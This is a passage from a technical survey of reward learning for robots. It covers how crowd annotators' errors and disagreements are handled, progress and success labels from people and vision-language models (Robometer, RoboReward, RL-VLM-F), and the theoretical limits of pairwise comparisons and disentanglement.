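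Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, avoid the repeated questions. Their method learns one reward model for everybody and a trust value αₖ for each annotator k:

P(annotator k prefers A to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−αₖ·(R(A) − R(B)))]

This αₖ is unrelated to the α in HuGE. If A scores 2 points higher than B, an annotator with αₖ = 1 should choose A 88% of the time, and one with αₖ = 0, who is guessing, should choose it 50% of the time. An annotator with αₖ = −1 should choose A 12% of the time, so the method treats that annotator's vote for B as evidence for A. Such a person might have mixed up the left and right buttons.

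The method learns the trust values and the reward model together, so annotators don't need to answer any of the same questions. As with Ana, Ben and Carl, reversing the sign of every trust value and every reward fits the answers equally well, but a robot trained on the reversed reward would do the opposite of what people want. Hosseini and colleagues found that the method chose the correct sign about 99% of the time when most simulated annotators were reliable. It also led to better policies than standard methods in four simulated control tasks.

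### Errors that everyone shares

The calculations above depend on annotators making independent errors. But annotators see the same images and read the same instructions, so they can make the same mistakes. For example, a wheeled robot might be just behind a sofa, with the goal on the other side. It looks very close to the goal in the picture, but it has to drive all the way around the sofa. Most people would probably choose this position over one that is farther away with a clear path.

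The table compares three crowds in which each person is right 80% of the time. In the first, all errors are independent. In the second, 10% of the questions mislead everyone and the remaining errors are independent. In the third, all errors are shared.

| People voting | Independent errors | 10% of questions mislead everyone | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% | 80% |
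| 5 | 94% | 89% | 80% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 90% | 80% |

Adding voters to the second crowd cannot raise accuracy above 90%. The remaining errors are also more harmful than random ones because they all concern the same kind of state, so the network cannot average them out and learns to rate being behind the sofa as good.

Estimating annotators' reliability can make this worse, because people who share a mistake agree with each other and look reliable. Someone who notices the sofa disagrees with them, so that person's vote counts for less. Questions with known answers help only if the researchers have anticipated the mistake and included a question that tests for it.

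HuGE is partly protected from this error, because it only leads the robot to explore from behind the sofa and doesn't teach the policy whether that is a good place to be. But the noise tests left out consistent errors like this one, which could use up much of the robot's training time.

### Disagreement that is not error

People can also give different answers because they want different things. In the earlier example, 60% of annotators judged only by speed and 40% only by care. Each may answer every question correctly by their own standard. With enough voters, a majority vote will almost always pick the faster run, and the resulting labels will no longer show that some annotators cared about a broken plate.

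If most pairs involve a choice between speed and care, the 40% of annotators who prefer care will consistently contradict the learned reward. A method with signed trust values would then give them negative trust and even count their votes for the careful run as evidence for the fast one.

Chhan and colleagues use the same signal to find minority groups instead. They simulated 15 annotators of a hopping robot, 11 who wanted it to move forward and 4 who wanted it to jump high. The two groups' weights had opposite signs. With 150 annotators, an automatic clustering method found the two groups, and voting separately within each group produced labels with an error rate of about 1% or less. After more training, the robot both moved forward and jumped high, the groups stopped disagreeing, and the method could no longer tell them apart.

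Agreement among annotators does not by itself show why a group differs from the majority. Four people who pressed the wrong button would produce a pattern similar to that of four people with a different preference. Somebody has to look at the answers and then decide whether to train one robot for each group or find a compromise.

How much annotators disagree depends partly on the question they are asked. "Which state is closer to the goal?" has a largely factual answer once everyone has seen the goal, but for "Which clip is better?" each annotator must decide what counts as better. HuGE asks the first question, which may be one reason it worked well with a varied crowd.

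### Recent work with real crowds

Most of these aggregation methods have been tested only on simulated annotators, whose errors follow formulas the researchers chose. Results with real crowd labels have been less encouraging. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), none of the methods tested predicted crowdsourced preferences for simulated tasks well. Choosing the most informative questions, which often helped with synthetic labels, did no better than choosing questions at random. The paper suggests that the crowd held several conflicting preferences, which a single reward model could not represent.

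*PrefMoE* trains four reward models, called experts, with labels that include answers from a pool of 100 crowd annotators. A separate network weights each expert's score according to the clip. This method had the best average in each of three groups of simulated tasks, although no method was best on every task. Because the weights do not depend on who judged the clip, the model gives each clip a single score even when two annotators disagree about the same pair. The model therefore cannot represent different annotators' standards separately, although it can adapt to different situations.

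On real robots, researchers still check the crowd's work. *CrowdMAPS* (Song, Chandirasekar and colleagues, 2026) collected labels from 47 people, most of whom had never used a robot arm. In scenes that a real arm had already visited, they marked other positions the gripper could move to next, so their labels are closer to demonstrations than to comparisons. A researcher reviewed every submission and accepted between 51% and 98% of them, depending on the task.

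Policies trained on ten positions per scene succeeded in 74% of attempts on average, compared with 39% for policies trained on one. When Song and colleagues replaced the crowd's positions with random variations on the recorded one, the success rate was only 43%, so the differences between people's answers were useful. A robot can often grasp an object in several good ways, and a majority vote would have discarded that variety.

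## Success and progress labels, from people and from models

A comparison ranks two states or two clips. A robot practising on its own also has to detect whether it has finished the task and, if not, estimate how far it has got. Success labels and progress labels provide this information. People assigned the first such labels by hand. The general-purpose reward models of 2026 get most of theirs from recorded videos, where frame order indicates progress, and some from vision-language models (VLMs), which are pretrained networks that can answer questions about images.

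### Classifiers and reward sketches

A classifier can provide the reward by estimating the probability that the robot has succeeded. Training it requires images of both the finished and the unfinished task. If the task is to open a door, photographs of the open door are the positive examples. Negative examples are harder to collect, because a robot in training produces scenes that nobody anticipated, and the classifier may label some of them as successes by mistake.

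In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) kept retraining the classifier as the robot practised, using the robot's recent images as negative examples. This causes trouble once the robot starts to succeed, because some of the negative examples then show successes, such as an open door. Singh and colleagues therefore had the robot occasionally show a person an image that the classifier rated as a likely success, and the person confirmed or rejected it. People had to label only a tiny fraction of the images. The robot learned to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book on a shelf, with one to four hours of practice per task.

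Yes-or-no success labels don't distinguish a nearly open door from a closed one. In *Scaling Data-Driven Robotics with Reward Sketching and Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) had annotators draw a curve along a video's timeline, higher where the robot was closer to completing the task. This curve, called a reward sketch, labels every frame of an attempt, including those where the robot loses progress. The exact heights mean little, since nobody can say whether a half-turned handle is 30% or 40% of the task. The researchers therefore used each sketch mainly as a large batch of comparisons, training the reward model to give one moment a higher reward than another in the same attempt if the curve was clearly higher there.

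### A countdown to success

A single success label for a whole attempt can also produce progress labels, because the recording shows how long the robot took. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used this in 2025 to train π∗₀.₆, a vision-language-action model. Someone marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for every step before the last, which gets 0 if the attempt succeeded and a large negative number if it failed. A network called a value function learns to predict the total reward still to come. When success is likely, its prediction is roughly the negative of the number of steps left.

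Suppose the value function outputs −600 at one moment and −520 fifty steps later. The robot has come 80 steps closer to the end in 50 steps, so it is 30 steps ahead of the forecast. If the second output had been −580, it would have been 30 steps behind. The program uses this difference to mark recorded actions as better or worse than expected. The policy learns to imitate both kinds, with the mark as an extra input, and at run time the user always sets the mark to "better". Freeform Preference Learning uses its scores in the same way. When a person takes over to correct the robot, the person's actions always count as good.

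On some of its hardest tasks, Physical Intelligence more than doubled the number of tasks finished per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. But among successful attempts, the countdown measures only speed, so a robot that drops the plate the last few centimetres and finishes sooner gets a better value than one that puts it down gently.

### Labels from the order of frames

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, derived progress labels from frame order. They took eleven evenly spaced frames from each episode, drawing on 24 datasets, and labelled them 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. This needs no human labelling, but the labels keep rising even when a demonstrator pauses partway through. Operators also sometimes keep recording after the task is done, so Liang and colleagues checked ten trajectories from each data source to find where the task ended.

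The larger problem is that demonstrations contain almost no failures. A model that has seen only successes can do well in training by estimating how much time has passed, whatever the robot is doing. Researchers have found several ways to make failures from recordings of success:

- **Rewinding.** A video of a door opening, played backwards, shows progress being lost.
- **Changing the instruction.** A video of a robot opening a drawer is a failure if the instruction was to fold a towel.
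- **Cutting the ending.** A video that stops halfway shows a partly finished task.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOREWARD*, used the second and third. Their labels are grades from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect completion) for the end of an episode. They change an instruction by having a VLM describe the video and a language model propose other commands that the same video would fulfil only partly or not at all. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot would partly fulfil "place pepper in the shelf", because the robot moved the pepper, but would not fulfil "clean the pot on the stove" at all. A VLM then checks the labels and rejects those that don't fit. The researchers call this the inverse of hindsight relabelling, because it turns successes into failures.

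Five-level progress grades were chosen after a test in simulation. A vision-language model was trained to predict success only, a five-level grade or a continuous progress number, and each prediction was used as the reward for a robot. Both kinds of progress reward worked nearly as well as the true reward, and the learned success reward was clearly worse. Grades are also easier for people to give consistently than continuous numbers.

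The training set has 45,072 graded episodes, including natural successes and failures from RoboArena, a project in which people score robot policies on real tasks. A separate benchmark of 2,831 episodes contains only labels that a person has checked. Error is the average distance between the predicted grade and the correct one. For a model with 4 billion parameters, it was 0.85 with all the training data, 1.08 without the shortened videos and 1.45 without any artificial failures.

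It is less certain that artificial failures help with real robot failures. Apart from 1,000 RoboArena episodes, the benchmark consists of successful demonstrations, many of them altered in the same ways as the training data. On the RoboArena episodes, the error was 0.81 with the artificial failures and 0.80 without them. Every version of the model was also trained on other RoboArena episodes, which all use one type of robot. A fair test would need real failures from a type of robot whose failures were not in the training data.

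### Asking a vision-language model to compare images

A VLM can also replace the annotator directly. In RL-VLM-F, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) follow the loop of Christiano and colleagues but send the questions to a VLM. The program gives the VLM two images from the robot's practice and a description of the goal in words. The VLM first compares the images in free text. A second query turns this comparison into a label, which can be the first image, the second image or no preference.

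Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) report in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* that RL-VLM-F did better on all its tasks than asking a VLM for a score. RL-VLM-F also did better than rewards based on how closely a pretrained network's encoding of an image matches its encoding of the task description. VLMs, like people, seem to make comparisons more reliably than they assign scores.

Small VLMs are poor annotators. Müller and Kudenko (2026) tested two that run on a single graphics card in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. For each of seven simulated tasks, they took 100 images from successful attempts and asked the models about every pair in both orders. They checked the answers against the true distances between gripper, object and goal.

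| Model | Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis2 (16 billion parameters) | Press a button | 59% |
| | Open a window | 55% |
| | Open a door | 49% |
| | Open a drawer | 48% |
| Qwen3-VL (8 billion parameters) | Open a microwave | 75% |
| | Turn on a burner | 70% |
| | Flip a light switch | 60% |

Ovis2 chose the second image in 81–94% of cases, although each image appeared equally often in both positions. A model that always chose the second image would score 49.5%. When images appear in random order, the resulting errors largely cancel out because this bias favours each image equally often, so the labels carry a weak signal instead of a consistently wrong one.

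Müller and Kudenko make these labels usable by adding the learned score to a true reward for success through potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The robot learned faster than with the success reward alone on every task, but only slightly faster on the two where the labels were no better than chance. Adding the score directly to the success reward, in an adaptation of RL-VLM-F, interfered with learning on three tasks. When they replaced the VLM with a program of known accuracy, learning sped up when at least 60% of the program's labels were correct, and the robot still learned the task when all of them were wrong.

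This resembles HuGE, which also limits the damage from wrong labels by using them only for guidance. Something else then has to detect success. RL-VLM-F was meant for robots that have no reward for detecting success.

Katkuri and colleagues tried to get more out of each query by having a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rank three, four or five images at once. They trained the reward model with the Plackett-Luce formula, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. For images with scores R(A), R(B) and R(C),

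P(A first, then B, then C) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)) + exp(R(C))] × exp(R(B)) / [exp(R(B)) + exp(R(C))]

If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, A comes first with probability 67%, B then beats C with probability 73%, and the whole ranking has probability 49%. A ranking of four images contains six pairwise comparisons, so the researchers also tried splitting each ranking into pairs and using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

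| Simulated task | Rankings of four, Plackett-Luce | Rankings of four, split into pairs | RL-VLM-F | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 86% | 84% | 92% | 86% |
| Close a door | 48% | 52% | 39% | 100% |
| Press a button | 41% | 45% | 28% | 88% |

The oracle is presumably a policy trained on the simulator's own reward. Each figure averages only five training runs, which varied widely, and none of the three methods that use a VLM is clearly best in the table. None of the nine tests comparing Plackett-Luce with split rankings was significant after correction. The advantage of ranking is that it needed half as many queries per run (728) as RL-VLM-F (1,456).

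All the VLM methods fell far short of the oracle on two of the three tasks, even though the researchers chose tasks with an obvious visual result, set up special camera positions and made the robot transparent so that it would not block the view. The VLMs they tried struggled with grasping. In their preliminary tests on a reaching task, Qwen3-VL never produced a successful policy, although its labels were good enough for shaping in Müller and Kudenko's experiments.

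### How often models agree with people

In *OSCAR*, Wu and Gao (2026) needed an automatic judge for videos of robot attempts, so they compared success labels from GPT-5, a large VLM, with human ones. They gave GPT-5 the task instruction and 32 frames from each of 100 real RoboArena clips, half of which people had marked as successes and half as failures. GPT-5 agreed with the human labels on 45 of the 50 failures but only 33 of the 50 successes, or 78 of the 100 clips overall.

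Wu and Gao conclude that the model underreports success, which is a safe error when comparing finished policies. The same error rates affect a robot in training differently, because almost all of its early attempts fail. The table applies these error rates to 100 attempts at different true success rates.

| True success rate | Successes that GPT-5 would reward | Failures that it would reward | Share of rewarded attempts that succeeded |
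|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33 | 5 | 87% |
| 20% | 13 | 8 | 62% |
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 42% |
| 5% | 3 | 10 | 26% |

A robot that succeeds in one attempt out of ten would therefore receive more than half of its rewards for failures. This calculation assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same as the robot changes. That is optimistic because a policy may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

How closely models agree with people also varies with the scene. On the benchmark by Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, GPT-5 was wrong by 0.81 grades on average, but its error ranged from 0.28 on one dataset to 1.37 on another. The smaller GPT-5 mini had an average error of 0.69. The researchers' own 8-billion-parameter model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest average of 22 models, at 0.67, but was off by 1.39 grades on a dataset with a two-armed robot. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind had trained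 to reason about physical scenes, came eleventh. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may agree with people more often.

Human labels can still be worth paying for. *Beyond Pixels* presents FLORA, a method that learns a reward from five demonstrations, using the order of the frames and GPT-4.1's labels for the stage of the task in each frame. Replacing GPT-4.1's labels with human ones raised the correlation between the learned and true rankings of attempts from 0.80 to 0.84, and from 0.57 to 0.68 when objects were in new positions. In both cases, the reward followed time within a successful attempt as closely as before.

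### How Robometer learns from successes and failures

Failed attempts are plentiful, but the order of their frames does not provide progress labels. Liang and colleagues designed Robometer to learn from these attempts by comparing whole trajectories.

The training set, RBM-1M, contains over a million trajectories from 21 types of robot and from people. It combines expert demonstrations on robots, videos of people doing everyday tasks, simulated attempts and failed attempts. Demonstrations have a final progress of 1. Some attempts, such as those from RoboArena, have a partial score, and many failures have no score.

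Robometer is a version of Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters. During training it receives an instruction and two videos of eight frames each. Both always have the same number of frames, so the model cannot use length as a clue to quality. After each frame of the first video, the researchers insert a marker at which the network outputs progress and success. It can use only the current and earlier frames there, as it would while a robot is still moving. A marker after both videos is where the network outputs a preference. The total loss is the sum of three parts:

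Loss = Loss (preference) + Loss (progress) + Loss (success)

**Preference.** The network outputs the probability that the first video fulfils the instruction better. The loss is the same cross-entropy as for other comparisons.

In a demonstration of T frames, the progress target for frame t is t/T. The network predicts a probability for each of ten bins between 0 and 1, and the target is also spread over the bins. For example, if two neighbouring bins are centred on 0.45 and 0.55, a target of 0.5 puts half the probability on each. The loss is the cross-entropy between the target and predicted distributions, averaged over the frames. The reward used later is the average of the bin centres, weighted by the predicted probabilities. With bins, the network can represent a situation that could be either 20% or 80% complete, whereas a single-number prediction would be something like 50%.

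The success label is 1 for the last frame of a demonstration and 0 for the others. Because most frames are labeled 0, the loss gives more weight to the rare successes.

Robometer predicts preferences with a separate output that takes both videos as input, whereas in the Bradley-Terry model the probability of a preference depends on the difference between two rewards. A comparison therefore doesn't directly train Robometer to give the better video a higher progress score. It can affect the score only through the layers that the outputs share, by training those layers to detect features that distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

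Nobody had to label the pairs for this purpose. The program builds them in three ways:

1. **Different outcomes.** Two attempts share an instruction, but one went better. A demonstration beats a failure, and a higher partial score beats a lower one. An unscored failure has no progress target, so it trains the network only through the comparison.
2. **Different tasks.** Two videos come with different instructions, and the program keeps one instruction at random. The video that belongs to it wins, and the other gets a progress target of 0 throughout.
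3. **Rewound video.** The program takes a stretch of a demonstration as the winner. The loser either plays the same stretch and then runs partly backwards, or plays it entirely in reverse. Its progress targets fall as the video goes back.

In a rewound door video, for example, the door might open from 10 to 60 degrees and then swing back to 40. The model has to lower its progress score as the door swings back, which it would never have to do if it were trained only on ordinary demonstrations. Only the first method needs real failures, and they must be labeled as failures.

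### What the comparisons add

To test Robometer, Liang and colleagues recorded 976 new trajectories at three institutions with six embodiments, three of which do not appear in the training data. They measured how well the reward follows time within a successful video. They also used Kendall's rank correlation to check whether the final rewards put failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task in the right order. This correlation is the share of pairs of attempts in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.64 means 82% of pairs are in the right order.

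| What the model trained on | Correlation with time in successful videos | Rank correlation between attempts | Final reward of successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and preferences, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress and preferences, with failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

A model trained only on progress labels tracks progress in successful attempts almost perfectly, but it gives failed attempts nearly the same final reward as successful ones. It seems to have learned how a robot looks as it works more than how the finished task looks. Benchmarks that use only successful videos would not reveal this problem.

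The preferences account for most of the improvement, even before the model is trained on any real failures. Adding failed attempts then raises the rank correlation by another 0.10. In a smaller experiment in simulation, failed attempts mattered more than preferences. The rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.74 with preferences and to 0.92 with failures. For that experiment, the researchers had added 1,929 failed attempts to 1,709 successful ones, so failures made up more than half of the data.

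The pretrained VLM also matters. A network with 500 million parameters and a different design, trained on the same labels, reached a rank correlation of 0.01. But VLM pretraining alone is not enough. On a separate collection of about 11,000 robot successes and failures, Robometer scored 0.44 without further training and 0.80 after training on it. The original Qwen3-VL, trained on the same collection, scored 0.10.

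RoboReward's 4- and 8-billion-parameter models scored 0.50 and 0.47 on the new recordings. Part of Robometer's lead comes from its much larger dataset. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's data, it scored 0.55, so the method accounts for perhaps a third of its original lead over the 4-billion-parameter model.

### Results on real robots

Both teams used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, with their own reward models, to improve policies that already worked occasionally. The table shows success rates, each measured over 20 attempts.

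| Task | Before training | RoboReward | Robometer | Other rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy monkey on a towel | 5% | 50% | not tested | Human 75%, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 10% |
| Pull a drawer open | 10% | 80% | not tested | Human 90%, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 45% |
| Single-stage task | 20% | 55% | 85% | none |
| Two-stage task | 20% | 20% | 70% | none |

The first two rows come from Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues and the last two from Liang and colleagues. In the first two tasks, a person who gave one success label per attempt was still the best source of reward, although the gap was small for the drawer. The human reward was also the least detailed because it didn't grade partial progress, so its advantage must come from being right more often.

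In the single-stage task, the robot reached an 85% success rate in 45 minutes or less. Robometer supplied a reward during each attempt and detected when the attempt had succeeded, so people only had to reset the scene. In the two-stage task, a vision-language model split the instruction into stages in advance, and Robometer's success output determined when the robot moved to the next stage.

RoboReward often gave the highest grade for picking up the wrong object, which ended the attempt too early and rewarded the mistake. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoboReward, because it was trained to grade whole episodes, while Liang and colleagues used it to guide and stop attempts in progress. The 85% and 55% success rates are 17 and 11 successes out of 20, so the difference could be partly luck. The two-stage result, 14 successes against 4, is much clearer.

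A reward model can also sort existing recordings. Liang and colleagues used Robometer to pick relevant stretches from a large unlabelled collection, and policies trained on them succeeded 4.5 times as often as policies trained on the best alternative method's selections. Robometer was also the best of five methods at spotting failures in 100 recordings. Its F1 score, which balances missed failures against false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini.

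Wu and colleagues let a robot attempt each of four tasks 60 times and scored the recordings with their progress model. They discarded low-scoring attempts and trained the policy to imitate the rest, giving more weight to those with higher scores. For comparison, they did the same with scores from the original Qwen3-VL.

| Task | Before | Scores from original Qwen3-VL | Scores from trained progress model |
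|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Pull out a tissue | 8% | 95% | 88% |

Each figure comes from 60 test attempts, which makes these results among the more precise ones on real robots. The original VLM's scores were excellent for the tissue task but harmful for the can and drawer tasks, evidently because they favoured the wrong attempts. Training the VLM only on the order of frames made its scores useful on all four tasks.

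### Choosing between reward models

Large Reward Models trains three separate models, whereas Robometer trains one model with three outputs. All three start from Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters. The first predicts which of two frames is closer to the goal, the second estimates progress in steps of 0.1, and the third predicts whether the task is complete. Each outputs ordinary text, which a program converts to a number.

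On held-out frames, this training brought modest gains. The average error in progress fell from 0.38 to 0.30, and accuracy on completion stayed at 69%. A model that always answers 0.5 would have a lower average error, 0.27, if the test frames cover the eleven levels evenly, as the training frames do. But a constant answer is useless as a reward, because it never rises when the robot gets closer to the goal. For training a robot, the more relevant test is how well the estimates track progress within each attempt. In simulated attempts, the trained model's estimates had an average within-attempt correlation of 0.58 to 0.67 with the simulator's own measure of progress.

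Wu and colleagues also compared reward models by training one policy with each on simulated tasks that were not in their own models' training data.

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 55.6% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |
| Robometer | 57.4% |
| Large Reward Models, progress | 58.9% |
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

TOPReward uses a VLM's probability that the task is complete, without further training the VLM. These figures do not show which of the best two models is better, because each comes from a single trained policy, and repeated tests of the same policy varied by one to three points. Even the simulator's own reward added only five points, so the experiment could do little to distinguish good reward models from mediocre ones. It does suggest that a poor reward model can make a policy worse.

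Adding the outputs of all three Large Reward Models gave 55.3%, lower than any of them alone. The researchers had warned that the three scales were not naturally comparable, and the same problem arises when adding scores for speed and care. A comparison took about 7 seconds, while a progress estimate took about 0.4, because the comparison model writes out its reasoning first. To save time, the program computed a new reward only every ten steps and reused the old one in between.

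All these models need to work with kitchens, cameras and objects that their training data didn't include. *Beyond Pixels* tested this for FLORA and for ReWiND, an earlier reward model that learns progress from images and rewound videos. FLORA tracks points on the gripper and the objects in three dimensions, and its reward is a short program that uses their relative positions. The researchers trained both on demonstrations of a robot opening a box, then used each unchanged to train policies under new conditions for 30 minutes. After the camera was moved by nearly 45 degrees, the robot succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts with FLORA and 2 with ReWiND. With two new boxes, it succeeded in 18 and 17 attempts with FLORA and in none with ReWiND. The test didn't include Robometer or RoboReward. FLORA's advantage comes partly from having the relevant objects specified for it, much as weakly-supervised control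 relies on a list of factors.

Robometer has limitations that more video may not fix. Liang and colleagues note that it processes only a sample of the frames, so it can miss a brief but important event in a long task. It also can't detect contact forces or a weak grip until the object visibly slips.

New reward models have appeared almost monthly since. Wu and colleagues list five from May to August 2026. These mostly recombine the same ideas. *DenseReward* generates artificial failures, *Dream2Reward* learns from successful demonstrations alone, and *VLM-AR3L* combines absolute scores with comparisons. *ProcVLM* ties progress to the steps of a procedure, and *SARM2* estimates it separately for each stage of a task, which avoids assuming that progress rises evenly with time.

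## What the labels reveal about the goal and what they leave open

The answer to a comparison carries at most one bit of information because there are only two possible answers. Even unlimited correct answers can fail to determine important things, such as how far apart two door positions are. Researchers have worked out several of these gaps exactly, mostly by assuming unlimited labels and perfect training.

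### How much one answer tells

There are 256! ways (256 × 255 × … × 1) to order 256 images by door angle. Identifying one of them takes log₂(256!), or about 1,684, bits. Each comparison gives at most one bit, so any method that always finds the exact order must sometimes make at least that many comparisons. Binary insertion needs at most 1,793. It adds images to a sorted list one at a time, comparing each new image with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Comparing every pair of images would take 32,640 comparisons.

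Random pairs are much less efficient. Only a direct comparison can show which of two neighbouring images in the order ranks higher, since every other image ranks above both or below both. A random sample of 1,024 pairs would include about eight of the 255 neighbouring pairs. A 50% chance of including all 255 would require roughly 32,550 of the 32,640 possible pairs. Jamieson and Nowak (2011) prove in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* that random questions remain this inefficient even when simple geometry limits the possible orders.

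Mistakes further increase the number of answers needed. If an annotator gets a random 20% of answers wrong, each answer supplies at most 0.28 bits, so an exact sort would need more than 6,000 answers.

In the simulated experiments on weakly supervised control, about 1,000 labeled pairs of images were generally enough to train a useful encoder, partly because a robot doesn't need the exact order of the images. For example, swapping two images that show the door at 40 and 41 degrees barely changes the reward.

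The other reason is that a network does not learn a separate position for each image. It learns a rule that computes a number from the pixels, and a simple rule can produce only some of the possible orders. Jamieson and Nowak study a case in which each object is a point in a known space with d dimensions, and objects rank by their distance from an unknown reference point. For n objects, the number of possible orders is then about

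n²ᵈ / (2ᵈ·d!)

With 256 objects in a plane, there are about 2²⁹ possible orders, so 29 bits identify the order instead of 1,684. The ranking algorithm skips every question whose answer follows from earlier answers. For n objects in d dimensions, it needs on average a number of comparisons proportional to d·log n. A robot's encoder also has to learn the space from images, so it will need far more than 29 labels.

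In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) considers it an important limitation of comparisons that each answer gives little information, whereas a demonstration shows what a person does at every step. He proposes choosing the questions that should be most informative and asking for richer answers, such as how much better one trajectory is than the other. An answer on a five-point scale can carry up to 2.3 bits.

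### Consistency and restrictiveness

Counting bits does not show what the answers are about. Shu and colleagues' theory splits the disentanglement of representations into two properties. Their example is a generator that draws objects using three latent variables, z₁, z₂ and z₃, which are meant to control size, shape and colour respectively.

- **Consistency:** z₁ is consistent with size if the size stays the same whenever z₁ does, whatever happens to z₂ and z₃.
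- **Restrictiveness:** z₁ is restricted to size if changing z₁ alone changes nothing except the size.

A latent disentangles a factor if it has both properties. Neither implies the other, as three simple generators show:

| Size | Shape | Colour | Is z₁ consistent with size? | Is z₁ restricted to size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | Yes | Yes |
| z₁ | z₂ | z₃ + z₁ | Yes | No, it also changes the colour |
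| z₁ + z₂ | z₂ | z₃ | No, z₂ also changes the size | Yes |

The formal definition of consistency covers any group of factors I. Let m(image) be the true values of those factors. The latents z_I are consistent with them if

E‖m(G(z_I, z_rest)) − m(G(z_I, z′_rest))‖² = 0

where G is the generator, and z_rest and z′_rest are two independent draws of the other latents. Restrictiveness has the same form, except that z_I changes, the other latents stay fixed and m measures the other factors.

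Shu and colleagues prove several rules for combining these properties:

- A group of latents is consistent exactly when the remaining latents are restricted to the remaining factors. If shape and colour depend only on z₂ and z₃, then changing z₁ can affect only size.
- If two groups are consistent, so is their union. The same holds for restrictiveness.
- If two groups are consistent, so is their overlap. Consistency for size and shape together, and for shape and colour together, gives consistency for shape alone. Restrictiveness carries over to overlaps too.
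- If every single factor is consistent, every factor is disentangled.

### What rank pairs guarantee

Their main theorem is that rank pairs for a factor guarantee consistency, provided that the generator exactly reproduces the distribution of real labelled pairs. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that when the first latent is 0.50, the generator draws the door at 30 degrees in dim scenes and 40 degrees in bright ones. Raising the latent to 0.51 in a dim scene leaves the door near 30 degrees. The program then labels this dim image as having a wider door than the bright image at 0.50, where the door is at 40 degrees. Correctly labelled real pairs never contain this mistake, so the two distributions differ, which contradicts the assumption that they match.

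The same labels do not guarantee restrictiveness. Suppose the camera also sees a cup on a round table, with cup positions spread evenly over the table whatever the door's angle. Annotators compare only the door's angle. A generator could use its first latent both to open the door and to rotate the cup's position around the centre of the table. The cup positions would still be spread evenly, so the generated images and labels would match the real ones perfectly. Shu and colleagues use a rotation like this in their proof.

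If annotators also compare the cup's two coordinates, the rotation no longer matches the data, because with the rotation the cup's position would depend on the door's latent as well as its own. Labels for every factor make every latent consistent, which by the last rule gives full disentanglement. With labels for only some factors, changing a labelled latent can still affect the unlabelled factors, but not the other labelled ones.

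Consistency is the half that matters for weakly-supervised control. The theorem also covers the encoder, where consistency means the door coordinate depends only on the door's angle. The reward uses only the coordinates on the user's list, so it doesn't matter whether moving the door also changes an unlisted coordinate. This fits the finding that the robot learned well without labels for irrelevant factors such as lighting.

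### Why practice looks better than the guarantee

Shu and colleagues trained 864 models on images of simple coloured objects, and supervised each model for consistency or restrictiveness on particular factors. The two properties were strongly correlated, although the theory gives no reason for a model with one to have the other. The researchers attribute the correlation to the models' inductive bias, the kinds of solution a network tends to find regardless of its labels. They left open why the bias exists, and a search through a public collection of over 10,000 models found exceptions to the correlation. In one, a coordinate determined the object's colour but also changed the type of object.

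Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, offer a possible explanation. Treat an image as a long list of pixel values, so that a small change in one factor moves the image in some direction. They assume that different factors move it in directions at right angles to each other:

(∂G/∂zᵢ) · (∂G/∂zⱼ) = 0 for every pair of factors i and j

Opening a door and dragging a cup change the picture in directions at right angles to each other if they affect separate parts of it. In the rotating generator, the directions are not at right angles, because the door latent also moves the cup and so overlaps with the cup's own latents. A network biased towards right angles would therefore tend to avoid the rotation. Earlier work found this bias in variational autoencoders, but Shu and colleagues used a different kind of network, so the explanation is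 plausible rather than established.

Simon and colleagues prove that, under this condition and some technical assumptions, a model can recover the factors without any labels. Their proof is consistent with the general result that unlabelled images are not enough, because it adds an assumption about how factors affect images. It also requires every combination of factor values to be possible, a requirement that physical scenes often violate. The recovered coordinates come in no particular order, so someone still has to find the one for the door.

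### Order does not fix spacing

Even a perfectly disentangled coordinate can have the wrong spacing, because Simon and colleagues' theorem allows any stretching of each coordinate. Rank pairs don't determine the spacing either, since they give only an order.

In weakly-supervised control, the spacing comes from the bell curve of the latents. If the generator matches the data exactly, the share of images with a smaller door angle must equal the share of latents with a smaller value. The coordinate z of a door at angle s is therefore

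z = Φ⁻¹(F(s))

where F(s) is the fraction of training images with an angle below s, and Φ⁻¹ converts a fraction into the matching point on the standard normal curve. The coordinate depends on the angle's rank among the collected images, not on its size in degrees.

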